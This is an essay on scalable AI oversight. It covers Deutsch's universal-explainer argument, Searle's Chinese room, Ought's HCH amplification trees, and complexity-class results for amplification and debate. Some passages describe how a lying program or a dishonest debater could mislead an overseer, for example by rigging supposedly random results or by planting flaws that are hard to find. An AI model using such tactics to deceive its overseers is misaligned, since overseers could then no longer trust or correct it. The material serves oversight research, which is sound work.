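Even the unlimited crowd in the table is more than a million times slower than the computer. That doesn't by itself rule out amplification, because people only supply examples during training, and the model that imitates them runs at a computer's speed. If a person had replaced the splitting algorithm in the 2018 experiments and spent ten minutes on each question, the 24,000 questions of the longest task would have taken 4,000 hours, or two years of full-time work. Real tasks might need far more examples, but a large organisation could pay for many times that much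 work.

How much each human step achieves matters more. A model with 7 billion parameters performs about 7 billion multiply-and-add steps for every token it writes. If the people in the tree solve a problem by acting as clerks who carry out a program, and the model learns to imitate them, it has to write out the results of their steps. Even if it needed only one token to report the result of each multiply-and-add, it would do about 7 billion times as much computation as running the program directly.

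The system can take only a small number of the steps that achieve more. If it is allowed to run ten times slower than a rival, it can make ten calls to the model for each one the rival makes. In Christiano's salt-and-sugar example, the person asked the model three questions. If each had needed three questions of its own, the total would have been twelve, which is over the limit. The training step is supposed to reduce the number of calls again, because the model learns to give in one call an answer that previously took several. This works only where there is a quicker route to the answer, and there is no general way to find out what a program will print in much less time than it takes to run it. Amplification therefore can't rely on people's ability to run any program. The people have to find subquestions that draw on what they know and recognise, as Turing did when he looked at the chessboard.

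## Does being able to run any program mean being able to understand anything?

When Turing saw that a knight could take a bishop, he was using his knowledge of chess, which accurate rule-following alone would not have given him. Running a program and understanding something therefore look like different abilities. David Deutsch thinks they are closely connected. He calls people universal explainers, able to understand anything that has an explanation, and part of his case is that a brain can run any program. He concludes that other minds could differ from ours only in speed and memory. If he is right, overseers could eventually understand any reasons behind an AI system's advice, though they might need years of teaching or better equipment.

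### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, argues that all thinking is a form of computation, and that any computer with a universal set of elementary operations can emulate any other by reproducing its computation step by step. He concludes that human brains, being such computers, can think anything an artificial mind can, subject to limits of speed and memory that technology can remove. In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, he says that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same computer to speed up their own thinking.

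The first premise comes from physics. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, Deutsch argues that some program could emulate whatever the laws of physics make an object do, in as much detail as we like. Brains are physical objects, so some program does what a brain does. Penrose would disagree, but we can grant the premise here because the difficulty is in a later step of the argument.

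Deutsch uses "thinking" only for processes that create explanations. Like the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that people create explanations by making guesses and then criticising them. In one of his examples, a prehistoric learner watches someone cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather dry kindling. Nobody can copy such complicated behaviour without some idea of what its parts are for, so the learner has to guess the purpose of each action and correct the guesses that turn out wrong.

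In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch answers the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if we lack only speed or memory, computers can make up for it, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. He thinks that claiming we lack something no machine could supply amounts to saying that the world has no explanation, which he considers no better than appealing to the supernatural. The forum thread *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes the passage at length.

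### Running a program and having its ideas

Suppose an alien physicist has a theory that no human has understood, and we obtain a complete description of her brain as a program. If Deutsch's premises are true, a person with enough paper can run this program by hand. But that person wouldn't necessarily understand the theory. Perhaps the emulated alien would, but the person would only be looking up entries in a table.

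Deutsch's own view of what a person is widens the gap. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, he says, "I am a computer program." If so, what a brain can run is a fact about the machine, and the person is only one of the programs that could run on it. A laptop can run both a chess program and a word processor, but that doesn't mean the word processor can play chess.

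An old puzzle shows the difference between running a program and understanding its answer. Cut two diagonally opposite corners off a chessboard, which leaves 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, cover what remains? A clerk could run a program that tries every arrangement and, after an enormous number of steps, write down "no". Somebody else might notice that every domino covers one black square and one white one. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the cut board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and the dominoes can't cover it. This person also knows that the answer would be the same for any two missing squares of one colour, while the clerk would have to start again for each new pair.

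A Turing machine could follow either method, so computational universality doesn't distinguish between them. Contributors to the forum thread make a similar point. One says that understanding something means forming opinions about it and fitting it into a picture of the world, which people can often do without computing it at all. Another says that in kindergarten he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of logic, and so could have carried out any operation a computer can. But he wouldn't have known why he was doing it, and he couldn't have worked out any part of the procedure he forgot.

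Deutsch's defenders can reply that he never confused running any program with understanding anything. One of them, alanf, points out that the book discusses possible levels of universality below that of a universal explainer, which would make no sense if running programs were enough to make something a universal explainer. Deutsch also says that computer programs to date have no idea what they are doing or why. When the psychologist Steven Pinker remarked to him that a universal machine could in theory speak any language, drive a car and change a baby, Deutsch answered that the main thing it would lack was the knowledge. Somebody has to create the program first, and nobody can tell in advance what that will take. He said that a machine in 1900 that couldn't think about uranium could never have invented nuclear power, and nobody then would have known to include it.

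This reply is fair, but it gives the facts about computation a smaller role in the argument. They support the claim that no idea requires a special kind of brain tissue, but they don't show that someone who can explain some things can explain everything. On that point *The Beginning of Infinity* is more cautious than the 2019 essay. Deutsch writes that other levels of universality are conceivable, but that he knows of no plausible argument for them and tentatively assumes there are none.

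### The person in the Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known argument that running a program is not enough for understanding, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man matches the shapes of the characters against the rulebook and passes back the characters it specifies. The rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's. He is running a program for conversation in Chinese, but he doesn't understand a word of the conversation. Searle concluded that no computer understands anything merely because it runs a program, since the man has everything the computer has.

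Searle accepted that computers are useful for studying the mind. According to notes for the *DIC/ISC/CRIA Seminar in Cognitive Informatics*, he was disputing the claim that if a system that only computes could pass for a normal person in conversation on any subject for a lifetime, it would therefore understand what it was saying. The man in the room, who follows the program by hand, is an idealization, since a real person would not live nearly long enough to finish a page.

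The most common answer, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system (the man, the rulebook and his scratch paper) understands Chinese. Searle responded that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Supporters can say that his head would then contain two minds, much as one computer can run two programs, and that only one of them answers when we ask him in English whether he understands Chinese.

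I don't think anyone has settled this. Deutsch and Pinker disagreed about a closely related question, whether a person would survive if we replaced her neurons one at a time with chips that did the same job. Deutsch argued that nothing would be missing, and that anyone who disagrees must believe in something beyond the physical world. Pinker agreed that nobody else would notice a change, but said that her experience might still have ended, perhaps because it depends on what brains are made of. He doubted the question could ever be decided.

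Oversight doesn't depend on the answer, because the systems reply concedes the part that matters. Its supporters agree that the man, considered apart from the system, doesn't understand Chinese. Suppose we put an overseer in his place, the question is whether a new dam is safe, and the characters she copies out mean "yes". If we ask her in English whether she approves of the dam, she will ask what dam we mean. If the program is lying, she will copy out the lie as carefully as she would the truth. Her knowledge of engineering and her concern for the people downstream have no effect on the answer. If the system understands the question, then the judgement about the dam is the system's own, and the system is what she was supposed to be checking. (Yudkowsky has used Searle's room to raise a related worry about trees of people.)

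If the rulebook instead contained a Chinese–English dictionary, a grammar and instructions to answer truthfully, the overseer could translate the question, consider the dam and translate her opinion back. Her steps would mean something to her, and she could notice when one looked wrong. But this rulebook would not be a program in Turing's sense, since it relies on what she already knows. Amplification needs something like this rulebook, but universality guarantees only that any computation has a rulebook of the original kind, which she could follow without understanding it.

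### Might some truths be closed to us?

Deutsch would say that a patient enough teacher could always produce the second kind of rulebook. Several philosophers disagree. Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), called a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if the mind's ways of forming concepts could never lead it to grasp that theory. His main example is the link between brain and consciousness. We know consciousness by introspection and neurons by observation, and neither method gives us access to both. McGinn thought that some property of the brain explains the link, but that humans can't form a concept of that property.

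The linguist Noam Chomsky similarly distinguishes problems, which we have some hope of solving, from mysteries, which we don't. A rat can learn its way through many mazes, but not through one that requires a turn at every prime-numbered junction, because rats have no concept of a prime. Chomsky sees no reason why humans should be free of such limits. A child picks up a language quickly because her mind comes prepared for languages of a certain sort, and a mind prepared in this way will be badly suited to other things.

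Deutsch's charge of supernaturalism doesn't work against either of them. McGinn believed that the missing explanation was natural but unavailable to us. Quantum theory was true when the cleverest animals on Earth were apes, and their inability to understand it didn't make it supernatural. Claiming that a truth humans can't understand has no explanation at all assumes that humans can explain everything that has an explanation, which is the point in dispute.

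He gives a better answer in the interview with Patel. If some other mind had a concept we lack because it had a special piece of brain, that piece could only work by receiving signals and sending out others. An artificial device that computed the same signals could do the same job, and a person fitted with it would have the concept too. alanf argues more generally that, memory and speed aside, any limit on understanding "would have to come from some other factor", and he asks what that factor could be.

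One candidate is a person's existing ideas and habits, which Deutsch calls software. Patel cited a national literacy survey in which, by his account, 21 to 24 per cent of American adults couldn't do such things as find the expiry date on a driving licence. He asked whether these people could explain quantum computing, and Deutsch said yes. Deutsch argued that such a large group couldn't all have defective brains, so the obstacle must be software, and they could learn if they wanted to enough. He said his own relatives had quickly learned languages they never wished to speak when they were forced to migrate. But he also mentioned a man who would like to know Mandarin and never will, because he will never want it enough to go through the process.

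These answers may save the claim that people can in principle understand any truth, but they assume that people can change a great deal. An overseer who could follow the AI system's reasoning only with an extra piece of brain, or an upbringing in a different culture, can't follow it now. A contributor to the forum thread remarks that an augmented version of himself might come to understand anything and still be unable to explain it to him as he is today.

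The standard for understanding shouldn't be set too high, though. In a 2021 conversation, the economist Tyler Cowen told Deutsch that he would never understand the distribution of prime numbers, or even the market for copper, and asked why the universe should be any different. Deutsch replied that nobody fully understands anything in that sense. Overseers need only enough understanding to tell a good proposal from a bad one, which might be much less than it took to think of the proposal.

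### LeCun, Hassabis and the word "general"

The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that two well-known AI researchers argued publicly over a similar question in December 2025. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that people's view of themselves as general is "simply an illusion". Among his examples was chess, which he said people are bad at because they can't hold enough possible continuations in memory.

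Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which usually means the ability to act well in every environment a computer could simulate. He agreed that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. But in the Turing machine sense, he wrote, a general system can learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He described both the human brain and AI foundation models (large models trained on very broad data, such as language models) as "approximate Turing Machines". He also found it amazing that people, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all.

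In his answer, LeCun conceded that a trained person with an endless supply of pens and paper is Turing complete, meaning computationally universal, but objected that such a person would be hopelessly inefficient at most computations. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, develop this objection in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They call it "far from an obvious fact" that the brain is even approximately Turing-complete, which is compatible with LeCun's concession because a brain without paper has only finitely many states. Even if the brain were, they argue, limits of memory, time and attention let people handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

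A picture made of 100 black or white squares can take 2¹⁰⁰ forms, or about 10³⁰. A rule for sorting these pictures into two piles has to assign each one to a pile, so an arbitrary rule takes about 10³⁰ bits to write down. No brain could store that many, and neither could all the computers on Earth together, so nearly all rules for sorting even these simple pictures are beyond us.

However, nearly all of those rules are also patternless. The only way to state one is to list every picture and its pile, so there is nothing in it to understand. Nobody needs an AI system to follow such a rule, or an overseer to check that it did. Counting possible problems shows that people are not general in the strictest sense, but it has little bearing on Deutsch's claim, which concerns only things that have explanations. Chess is a fairer example, but LeCun thinks people lack the memory and speed for it, and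 Deutsch already allows for both.

Hassabis's argument has a gap too. Turing showed that one machine can *run* any program put on its tape, but Hassabis wrote of *learning* anything computable. U₁₅,₂, whose table has only thirty entries, is universal but learns nothing unless its tape contains a program that learns. Learning a rule can also be impossible in practice even when running it is easy. To learn one of the patternless rules from examples, a system would have to see practically every picture.

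Once we separate these questions, Hassabis and LeCun agree on a good deal. Both accept that people are universal in principle, given the right equipment, and that anything finite must specialise. In January 2026, Fortune also reported that both had told audiences at Davos that the large language models of the time were not a path to human-level intelligence, and that Hassabis had called current systems "nowhere near" it. Much of their remaining disagreement is over whether "general" should describe what a mind could do with unlimited resources or what it can do with the resources it has. An overseer has to work with the resources she has, so LeCun's usage is more relevant here.

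### Is there a threshold?

Deutsch's view implies a threshold. An animal below it can have elaborate skills but no explanations, and all minds above it can explain the same things. Patel raised the example of a cat that climbs onto a countertop and jumps at a door handle, although it has never seen another cat do so. To him, the cat seemed to have formed a theory and tried it out. Deutsch answered that a cat's genes supply a program flexible enough to work in new surroundings, just as a wolf's genes let it chase a rabbit through trees it has never seen. In his view, a cat can't tell a story, which he regards as the same kind of activity as explaining.

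There is a threshold beyond which a system can run any program. But a 4-gram table with extendable storage crosses it, so crossing it can't be what makes people special.

In online debates about AI risk, people who believe in a threshold for general intelligence have offered a different kind of evidence. We can usually work out what an animal is doing and why it succeeds. If minds were only bundles of specialised skills, we should expect some animals to have skills that baffle us. Octopuses, for example, might repeatedly do strange things that worked out well for them, and we would never discover why. Science has also extended our understanding to things our ancestors never had to deal with, and it has not yet met a definite limit.

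One reply is that this shows only that we are cleverer than octopuses, not that a still cleverer mind couldn't baffle us. Evidence of our own limits would also be hard to recognise, because nobody can give an example of an idea that people can't have. At most, as one contributor to the Deutsch thread says, we can notice that we are confused. We can, however, now study skills that we can't follow. AlphaFold, which Goldfeder and colleagues cite as a triumph of specialisation, predicts the shapes of proteins far better than earlier methods, but nobody has turned what it learned into an explanation that a biologist could use in its place. Deutsch could put this down to the size of the network, and so to memory, but the biologist would still be unable to check its reasoning.

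Other critics accept that a mind either is or isn't universal, but deny that becoming universal would change much. A mind could gradually gain more useful tricks and apply them more widely, becoming universal along the way without any sudden jump in what it can do. Some of these critics think language models may already be universal. One proposed test is to train a system only on what people knew up to a certain date, then see whether it can make the discoveries that came later. With a gap of a few years, the system might succeed just by combining facts that were already known, though not all by one person, but with a gap of eighty years, almost every human would fail too. Some length in between might work, but nobody has a good way to choose it.

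I suspect people did cross such a line, because no other animal has anything like science. But we only know what people above the line can explain after years of learning, usually with teachers and books. In Christiano's example of the textbook on general relativity, each copy of H has one day. A copy who gets halfway to understanding calculus in that day can pass on only as much of that understanding as fits into her answer.

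## What could many people working for a few minutes each compute together?

The workers in Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* have 15 minutes each, far less than the copy of H who has one day to study general relativity. Ought, a research organisation that studied amplification, started with the simplest way of using such workers and added one feature at a time to show what each contributes. With the right features, the workers can together run any program. Computer scientists have also proved how hard a question various groups of people and AI systems could answer if everyone did their part perfectly.

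### From one worker to a tree of questions

The simplest arrangement gives the task to one worker and returns whatever she writes. It can only solve problems that she can solve in 15 minutes.

A chain of workers can do more. Each of them receives the task, the number of workers still to come and the notes of the worker before her. For a task *x* and three workers, Ought writes this as

*f*(*x*, 3) = H(*x*, 0, H(*x*, 1, H(*x*, 2, "init")))

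where the innermost H goes first and starts with blank notes. The chain can be as long as we like, so the workers could think, sketch and revise for years. But each of them has to read the notes and rewrite them within 15 minutes, and at an ordinary reading speed she would get through fewer than 4,000 words in that time. The number of different notes that short is huge but finite. The chain is therefore a finite automaton, like the clerk whose notebook has a fixed number of pages.

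Ought's next step is to let workers ask one another questions. Suppose a worker has to calculate 351 × 5019. She can ask three other workers for 300 × 5019, 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019. They answer 1,505,700, 250,950 and 5,019, and she adds these to get 1,761,669. The worker who receives 300 × 5019 can ask another worker for 3 × 5019 and put two zeros on the end. If there is no limit on the number of workers, this tree of workers is called HCH.

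If the first worker's 15-minute clock keeps running while she waits for answers, everyone below her has to finish before it runs out, and she gains little by asking. If the clock stops, she can keep thinking past her limit while she waits. Ought prefers to stop the clock and, when an answer arrives, give her page to a new worker, who knows only what is written on it. To keep the tree from growing forever, each question comes with a budget of workers, and anyone who splits a question decides how much of the budget each part may use.

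### Passing on what nobody has read

The tree still can't sort a list of a million numbers, because the list is too long to show to the first worker. Ought solves this with pointers, which are labels for pieces of data. A worker can pass a pointer on without reading the data, or open it to see part of the data. For example, a worker who receives the question "What is #1 × #2?" might open the pointers to find 300 and 5019, or pass them on unopened in a question of her own.

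A worker who opens a label may find more labels inside. A long list, for example, can consist of its first number and a label for the rest. To sort the list, workers can keep halving it until each part contains a single number, then merge the parts in pairs. A worker who merges two sorted lists opens both and sees only the first number of each. If these are 17 and 23, she writes down 17, followed by a label for the result of merging what remains, which she leaves to another worker. Merging a million numbers this way takes about 20 million steps, each comparing at most two numbers.

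Pointers also make the system universal. In Ought's simplest argument for this, each worker carries out one step of a Turing machine, and the tape is a doubly linked list, with pointers from each square to the squares on either side. Workers never alter old data, because somebody elsewhere in the tree may be using it, so it is convenient to keep two chains of pointers, one leading left from the current square and one leading right. A worker's message then contains the state, the current symbol and a pointer to each chain.

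For example, when the machine that adds one to 1011 has come back to the last digit in state Carry, the worker receives "Carry, 1, left #1, right #2". According to the table, she must write 0, move left and stay in Carry. She makes a new label, #3, for "0, then #2", so the new 0 becomes the first square of the right-hand part. She then opens #1 and finds "1, then #4", so the message for the next worker is "Carry, 1, left #4, right #3". She doesn't need to know what else is on the tape. If she opens a label and finds nothing, she treats that square as blank, so the tape never runs out. The message always has four parts, however long the tape is.

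This works equally well whether each worker hands over to the next, as in a chain, or asks the next a question and waits for the answer, as in a tree. In either case, the storage the labels refer to must be able to grow without limit, like the clerk's supply of paper.

Researchers call HCH "weak" if workers exchange only messages short enough to read whole, and "strong" if the messages may also contain pointers. Strong HCH is universal, but the workers contribute very little to its universality. Ought suggests saving every answer and reusing it whenever another worker would see the same page. Two pages count as the same if they differ only in what is behind unopened pointers. Workers who run the small universal machine U₁₅,₂ can meet only thirty combinations of state and symbol, so after a few dozen saved answers the software could run any program without them.

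Ought goes on to describe other features, such as asking a helper a follow-up question, revising old pages and inspecting the whole tree of questions. They can't add to the programs that the system can run, since it can already run all of them, but they might help people to use it better. A helper who has finished a long calculation could answer a follow-up question without starting again, for example. (Nobody can store a person's state of mind and return to it later, so another worker would have to read the helper's page and answer in her place.)

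### How hard a question is

Researchers use complexity classes to compare methods of oversight more finely. Each class is a set of yes-or-no questions that programs can answer within some limit on time or storage. In the table, *n* is the length of the question.

| Class | Questions in it |
|---|---|
| P | A program can answer them in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial in *n*. |
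| NP | If the answer is yes, there is a proof of it that a program can check in polynomial time. |
| PSPACE | A program can answer them with a polynomial amount of storage, however long it takes. |
| EXP | A program can answer them in an exponential number of steps, such as 2ⁿ. |
| NEXP | As for NP, but the proof may be exponentially long, and so may the checking. |
| R | Some program always gives the right answer in the end, with no limit on time or storage. |

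Each class contains all the classes above it. Gödel's question to von Neumann, whether a proposition has a proof *n* symbols long, is in NP because anyone who had the proof could check it quickly. The question of who would win a board game with perfect play is in PSPACE if the game can't last too long. Turing's question of whether a machine will keep printing digits forever isn't in R.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) used these classes to study the oversight of AI. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020) extended this approach to amplification and several other proposals. In Hubinger's model, the person carries out whatever instructions we write without error, as long as they take only polynomial time. The AI model that helps her is perfectly trained, meaning it has learned exactly what the training rewards. A method reaches a class if,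 for every kind of question in the class, we can write instructions that guarantee that the perfectly trained model answers correctly. The person need not be able to check those answers, and she can trust them only because she knows the training was perfect.

### What a tree of workers can decide

The hardest questions in PSPACE include long statements built from "there is" and "for every". In this short one, *x*, *y* and *z* can each be true or false:

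There is an *x* such that, for every *y*, there is a *z* such that at least one of *x* and *y* is true and exactly one of *y* and *z* is true.

The worker who receives this statement asks one helper whether the rest of it holds when *x* is true, and another whether it holds when *x* is false. She needs only one yes, because one value of *x* that works is enough. Each helper asks two more workers about *y*, and needs a yes from both because the rest must hold for every *y*. Each of those workers asks two more about *z*. The eight workers at the bottom are told the values of all three letters and only have to check the two conditions.

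When *x* and *y* are both false, the first condition fails whatever *z* is, so the helper who took *x* to be false answers no. When *x* is true, *z* can always be the opposite of *y*, so the other helper answers yes. The worker at the top therefore answers yes. Evaluating the statement took 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 workers.

A statement with *n* letters needs 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 workers, but they form only *n* + 1 levels, and no message is longer than the statement plus the values chosen so far. One person could do all the work alone, branch by branch, keeping track of only one path through the tree at a time, so such questions need little storage even though they may take exponential time. By a standard theorem, every question in PSPACE can be quickly translated into a statement of this kind, so weak HCH can answer every question in PSPACE.

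Hubinger proved this another way by having each worker carry out one step of a Turing machine and write out the whole tape for the next worker. That works for PSPACE because the tape is never too long to copy. But a program that runs for an exponential number of steps can fill an exponentially long tape, which is too long for any message. Hubinger later found that weak HCH can handle these programs too, if each worker answers a question about a single square of the tape at a single step instead of writing out the whole tape.

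Suppose a worker has to say what the add-one machine, started on 1011, has on its third square after seven steps. She asks three other workers what was on the second, third and fourth squares after six steps, and whether the machine's head was on any of them and in which state. They tell her that the third square held a 1 and the head was on it in state Carry. According to the table, the machine then wrote 0 and moved left, so she answers 0. The other workers got their answers by asking about the tape after five steps, and so on back to the start, when the tape held 1011.

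These messages stay short even when the computation is enormous, because a step's number has far fewer digits than the computation has steps. Step 2¹⁰⁰, for example, takes only 31 digits to write. To answer an EXP question, the top worker asks what is on the square where the program writes its answer, at a step by which the program must have finished. Weak HCH can therefore solve every problem in EXP. It can't go further if messages are limited to a fixed polynomial length, because there are then only exponentially many possible questions, and an ordinary program could answer them all in exponential time.

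Irving and colleagues matched amplification with PSPACE rather than EXP, but they assumed a tree with only polynomially many levels. HCH has no limit on the number of levels, and the method for EXP needs one level for each step of the program.

With pointers, the workers no longer need short tapes or a time limit. They can run any program that is certain to stop, one step at a time as described above, so strong HCH reaches R. Hubinger's proof works backward from the last step. The worker who handles that step needs no help, so a perfectly trained model will give the right answer there. The worker before her relies only on that answer, so the model will be right there too, and so on back to the first step.

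If the program might never stop, this reasoning has no base case. Suppose H were told to ask the model the question she was given and copy its answer. Any model would then match her perfectly, whether its answers were right or wrong.

Hubinger also showed that people who only score answers can achieve as much as people who write them. In approval-based amplification, H rates the model's answer with help from other copies of the model. If she rates each answer by how close it is to the answer she would have given with that help, the model learns the same thing as in ordinary amplification. Hubinger gave a similar proof for recursive reward modelling, in which people use AI assistants to evaluate the next AI system.

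### Debate

Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better. In a debate, two AI systems, usually called Alice and Bob, take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides who won. They can settle the statement about *x*, *y* and *z* in three moves. Alice, who defends it, chooses *x*. Bob tries to make it false by choosing *y*, and Alice answers by choosing *z*. The judge then checks the two conditions once. Alice can win whatever Bob does if the statement is true, and Bob can win whatever Alice does if it is false, so the winner shows whether it is true when both play perfectly.

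Debate therefore reaches PSPACE, as a tree with polynomially many levels does, but it needs far less human work. For a statement with 50 letters, the tree needs about 2.25 quadrillion workers, while a debate needs 50 moves and one judge. The judge sees only one path through the tree, which is enough because both players know the whole tree and always choose the best branch available to them.

Debate can also expose a lie about a quantity that no judge could count. Suppose Alice says there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She must then say how many are below 50 and how many are between 50 and 99. Her two numbers must add up to 26, but the true ones are 15 and 10, so at least one of hers is false. Bob points to a false one, Alice splits that range again, and after at most seven rounds she is making a false claim about a single number, such as that 57 is prime, which the judge can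 check. For numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, a hundred rounds would be enough, while a tree of workers who tested every number would need about 10³⁰ workers.

Beth Barnes and Christiano extended debate in 2020 with cross-examination, in which a debater can question separate copies of the opponent that can't see each other's answers. This lets one debater, Alice, claim to have an exponentially long proof that nobody will ever write out. Her opponent, Bob, asks one copy of her for a line of the proof and another copy for a line it depends on. If the two lines don't fit together, he shows them to the judge. Alice's copies can stay consistent only if they all have the same complete proof in mind. With cross-examination, debate can solve any problem in NEXP.

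Another advantage of debate over amplification is that powerful AI systems choose what to discuss. In ordinary amplification, a person (or a model that imitates one) has to think of useful subquestions. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing where to go on holiday. If the judge can compare any two places, a debate needs only two moves. One AI names a place, and the other names a better one if it can. A tree that compares places in pairs needs ten levels to choose among a thousand.

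In exchange, debate relies on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues say that whether this is true in a given setting is an empirical question.

### Real people and real training

These proofs concern ideal people and ideal models, which differ greatly from real ones. A real worker can't solve every problem in P. A commenter on Hubinger's post pointed out that people can solve small puzzles of a type that is among the hardest in NP, but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, although that is in P. Complexity classes describe how the work grows as questions get longer, but if each worker has 15 minutes however long the question is, weak HCH can take in only finitely many different questions.

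The trees are also impractically large. If everyone alive worked around the clock in 15-minute sessions, the statement with 50 letters would take about eight years, and one with 100 letters would take about a quadrillion times as long. In the tree for the 50-letter statement, everyone on the same level can work at the same time, so enough people could finish in about a day. The method for EXP doesn't allow this, because each worker has to wait for answers about the previous step. A program of 2⁵⁰ steps would take about 32 billion years, however many people took part.

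Training a model to imitate the tree is supposed to avoid the work of running it. But some questions in EXP are provably outside P, so no model that answers in polynomial time can match weak HCH on all of them. One commenter on Hubinger's post argued that if the safety arguments for these methods apply only to perfectly trained models, and nobody can build such models, then we can't use those arguments to judge the safety of the models people can build. Another commenter agreed that the arguments don't automatically carry over, but thought it was still useful to know what perfect training would produce, just as we trust a learning algorithm more if somebody has proved that it would find the best policy with unlimited data and computing power.

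Perfect training also requires the training process to find the ideal. In Hubinger's proof for strong HCH, the model has to learn the steps in reverse order, from last to first. A real training process could stall at any step, and a few wrong answers low in the tree might make all the answers above them wrong, a problem discussed in the next section.

Irving and colleagues call their results "analogies only" and say they don't expect practical machine learning to achieve all of PSPACE. They think the results show that, at least in theory, what people can supervise need not limit what AI systems can do. Simpler methods do have this limit. If a person judges answers directly and without help, then even with perfect training she can only reward answers she can check, which in this model means answers to problems in NP.

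In all of Hubinger's proofs for HCH, the person acts as a clerk, looking up a row in a table or checking whether two conditions hold. The theorems would also hold for workers with no judgement, so they can't show that a tree of people would use its members' judgement.

### When nobody can see inside the judge

Suppose the judge has to decide whether a contract clause is fair. We can ask her, but we can't write down the rule she uses. Computer scientists call anything that answers questions without revealing its method an oracle. Some well-known theorems stop being true when the parties have to rely on one.

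The computer scientist Adi Shamir proved that a computer with little time can solve every problem in PSPACE by questioning a single powerful but untrustworthy program. The proof turns the question into an equation by replacing "true" and "false" with numbers, and the computer then tests the equation at randomly chosen values other than 0 and 1. If one step of the computation is a person's opinion of a contract, nobody has an equation for that step. We can ask her about the contract with or without a clause, which correspond to 1 and 0, but not about a contract where the clause has the value 7. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that Shamir's theorem is false once everyone involved can consult an oracle.

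A result "relativizes" if it remains true when all the parties can consult the same oracle. The alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute, where Irving now works, claims that "in order to be relevant to AI safety ..." (quoted in Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026, *How to Avoid Debate*). Debate relativizes because Alice and Bob only choose values for the letters, and the judge can evaluate the outcome by any means she likes, including her own opinion. The tree of yes-or-no questions relativizes for the same reason, since only the workers at the bottom have to evaluate anything.

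Another weakness of the 2018 version of debate is that an honest debater may need unlimited computing power. To choose her best move, Alice might have to search an exponentially large tree. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed what they call doubly efficient debate, in which the honest side needs little more computation than solving the problem takes, even against a liar with unlimited computing power.

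In the version with cross-examination, Alice writes out a complete solution in *T* steps, some of which may depend on human judgement. Bob points to a step he says is wrong, and the judge looks only at that step and the earlier results it uses. Bob needs just 20 binary digits to name one step among a million, and the number of human judgements stays the same however long the solution is. If an AI system drafts a very long contract, for instance, people would have to read only a few sentences to decide whether to reward the system.

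People don't always agree with one another or with themselves, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treated human answers as partly random. In one of their examples, a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn must exclude studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice leaves out one study and predicts that a person would find such a flaw in it with probability ¾. If Bob objects, the judge asks a number of people, and Alice wins if the fraction who find a flaw is close enough to ¾.

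Randomness also gives a liar a new way to cheat, as Irving and colleagues noticed in 2018. Alice could choose each supposedly random result so that it looks plausible by itself, even though the results together are extremely unlikely. In the 2023 design, Alice and Bob therefore each supply a number without seeing the other's, and the sum determines the result. If either number is truly random, neither debater controls the result.

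The number of human judgements needed depends on how sensitive the final answer is to individual judgements, which is measured by *K*. If the chance of a "yes" on each judgement changes by at most 1 percentage point, the chance of a final "yes" changes by at most *K* percentage points. The number of human judgements grows with *K*², so the method saves none once *K* is as large as the square root of *T*. Even when *K* is small, the constant number of judgements can be large. With *K* = 1, the published procedure has to measure people's opinions to within about a sixth of a percentage point, and by its formula this takes roughly 20 million answers to the disputed question. A less cautious design might need far fewer, but the theorem guarantees only that the number won't grow with the length of the solution.

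Doubly efficient debate also requires a solution whose every step a person could check, given enough time. An AI system might reach its conclusions in a way that can't be written out as such steps. Without this requirement, a dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument with a flaw that an honest debater would need exponential time to find. A later section covers prover–estimator debate, a newer design meant to deal with such arguments.

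### How much the judge has to look at

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) proved in *Debate is efficient with your time* that, for any question debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits of the debate the judge has to read grows no faster than the logarithm of the question's length. They estimated that the judge would have to read around 20 bits for a question a million bits long.

In this method, the debaters do the judge's reasoning as well as their own. Alice writes out every elementary operation the judge would have carried out to reach a verdict, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. If there are *m* operations, the judge reads log₂ *m* bits to find the one Bob means, and three more to check its two inputs and its result. For a billion operations, she reads 33 bits. She can't do much better, because if the answer depends on every bit of an *n*-bit question, she must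 read at least log₂ *n* bits.

That is very little reading, but both debaters have unlimited computing power in this result, and the judge is again checking an elementary operation. One bit of a transcript may be much easier to judge than one question about what is fair or harmful. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list such questions about human values, and debaters with limited computing power, among their open problems.

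Chen and colleagues would rather avoid debate because it needs two equally capable AI systems and a reason for one of them to be truthful. But with a single AI system, no general method can work with an oracle. If the final result depends on every one of a million human judgements, a single false one is enough to change it, and an overseer who can't rely on an opponent to point it out has to check them all.

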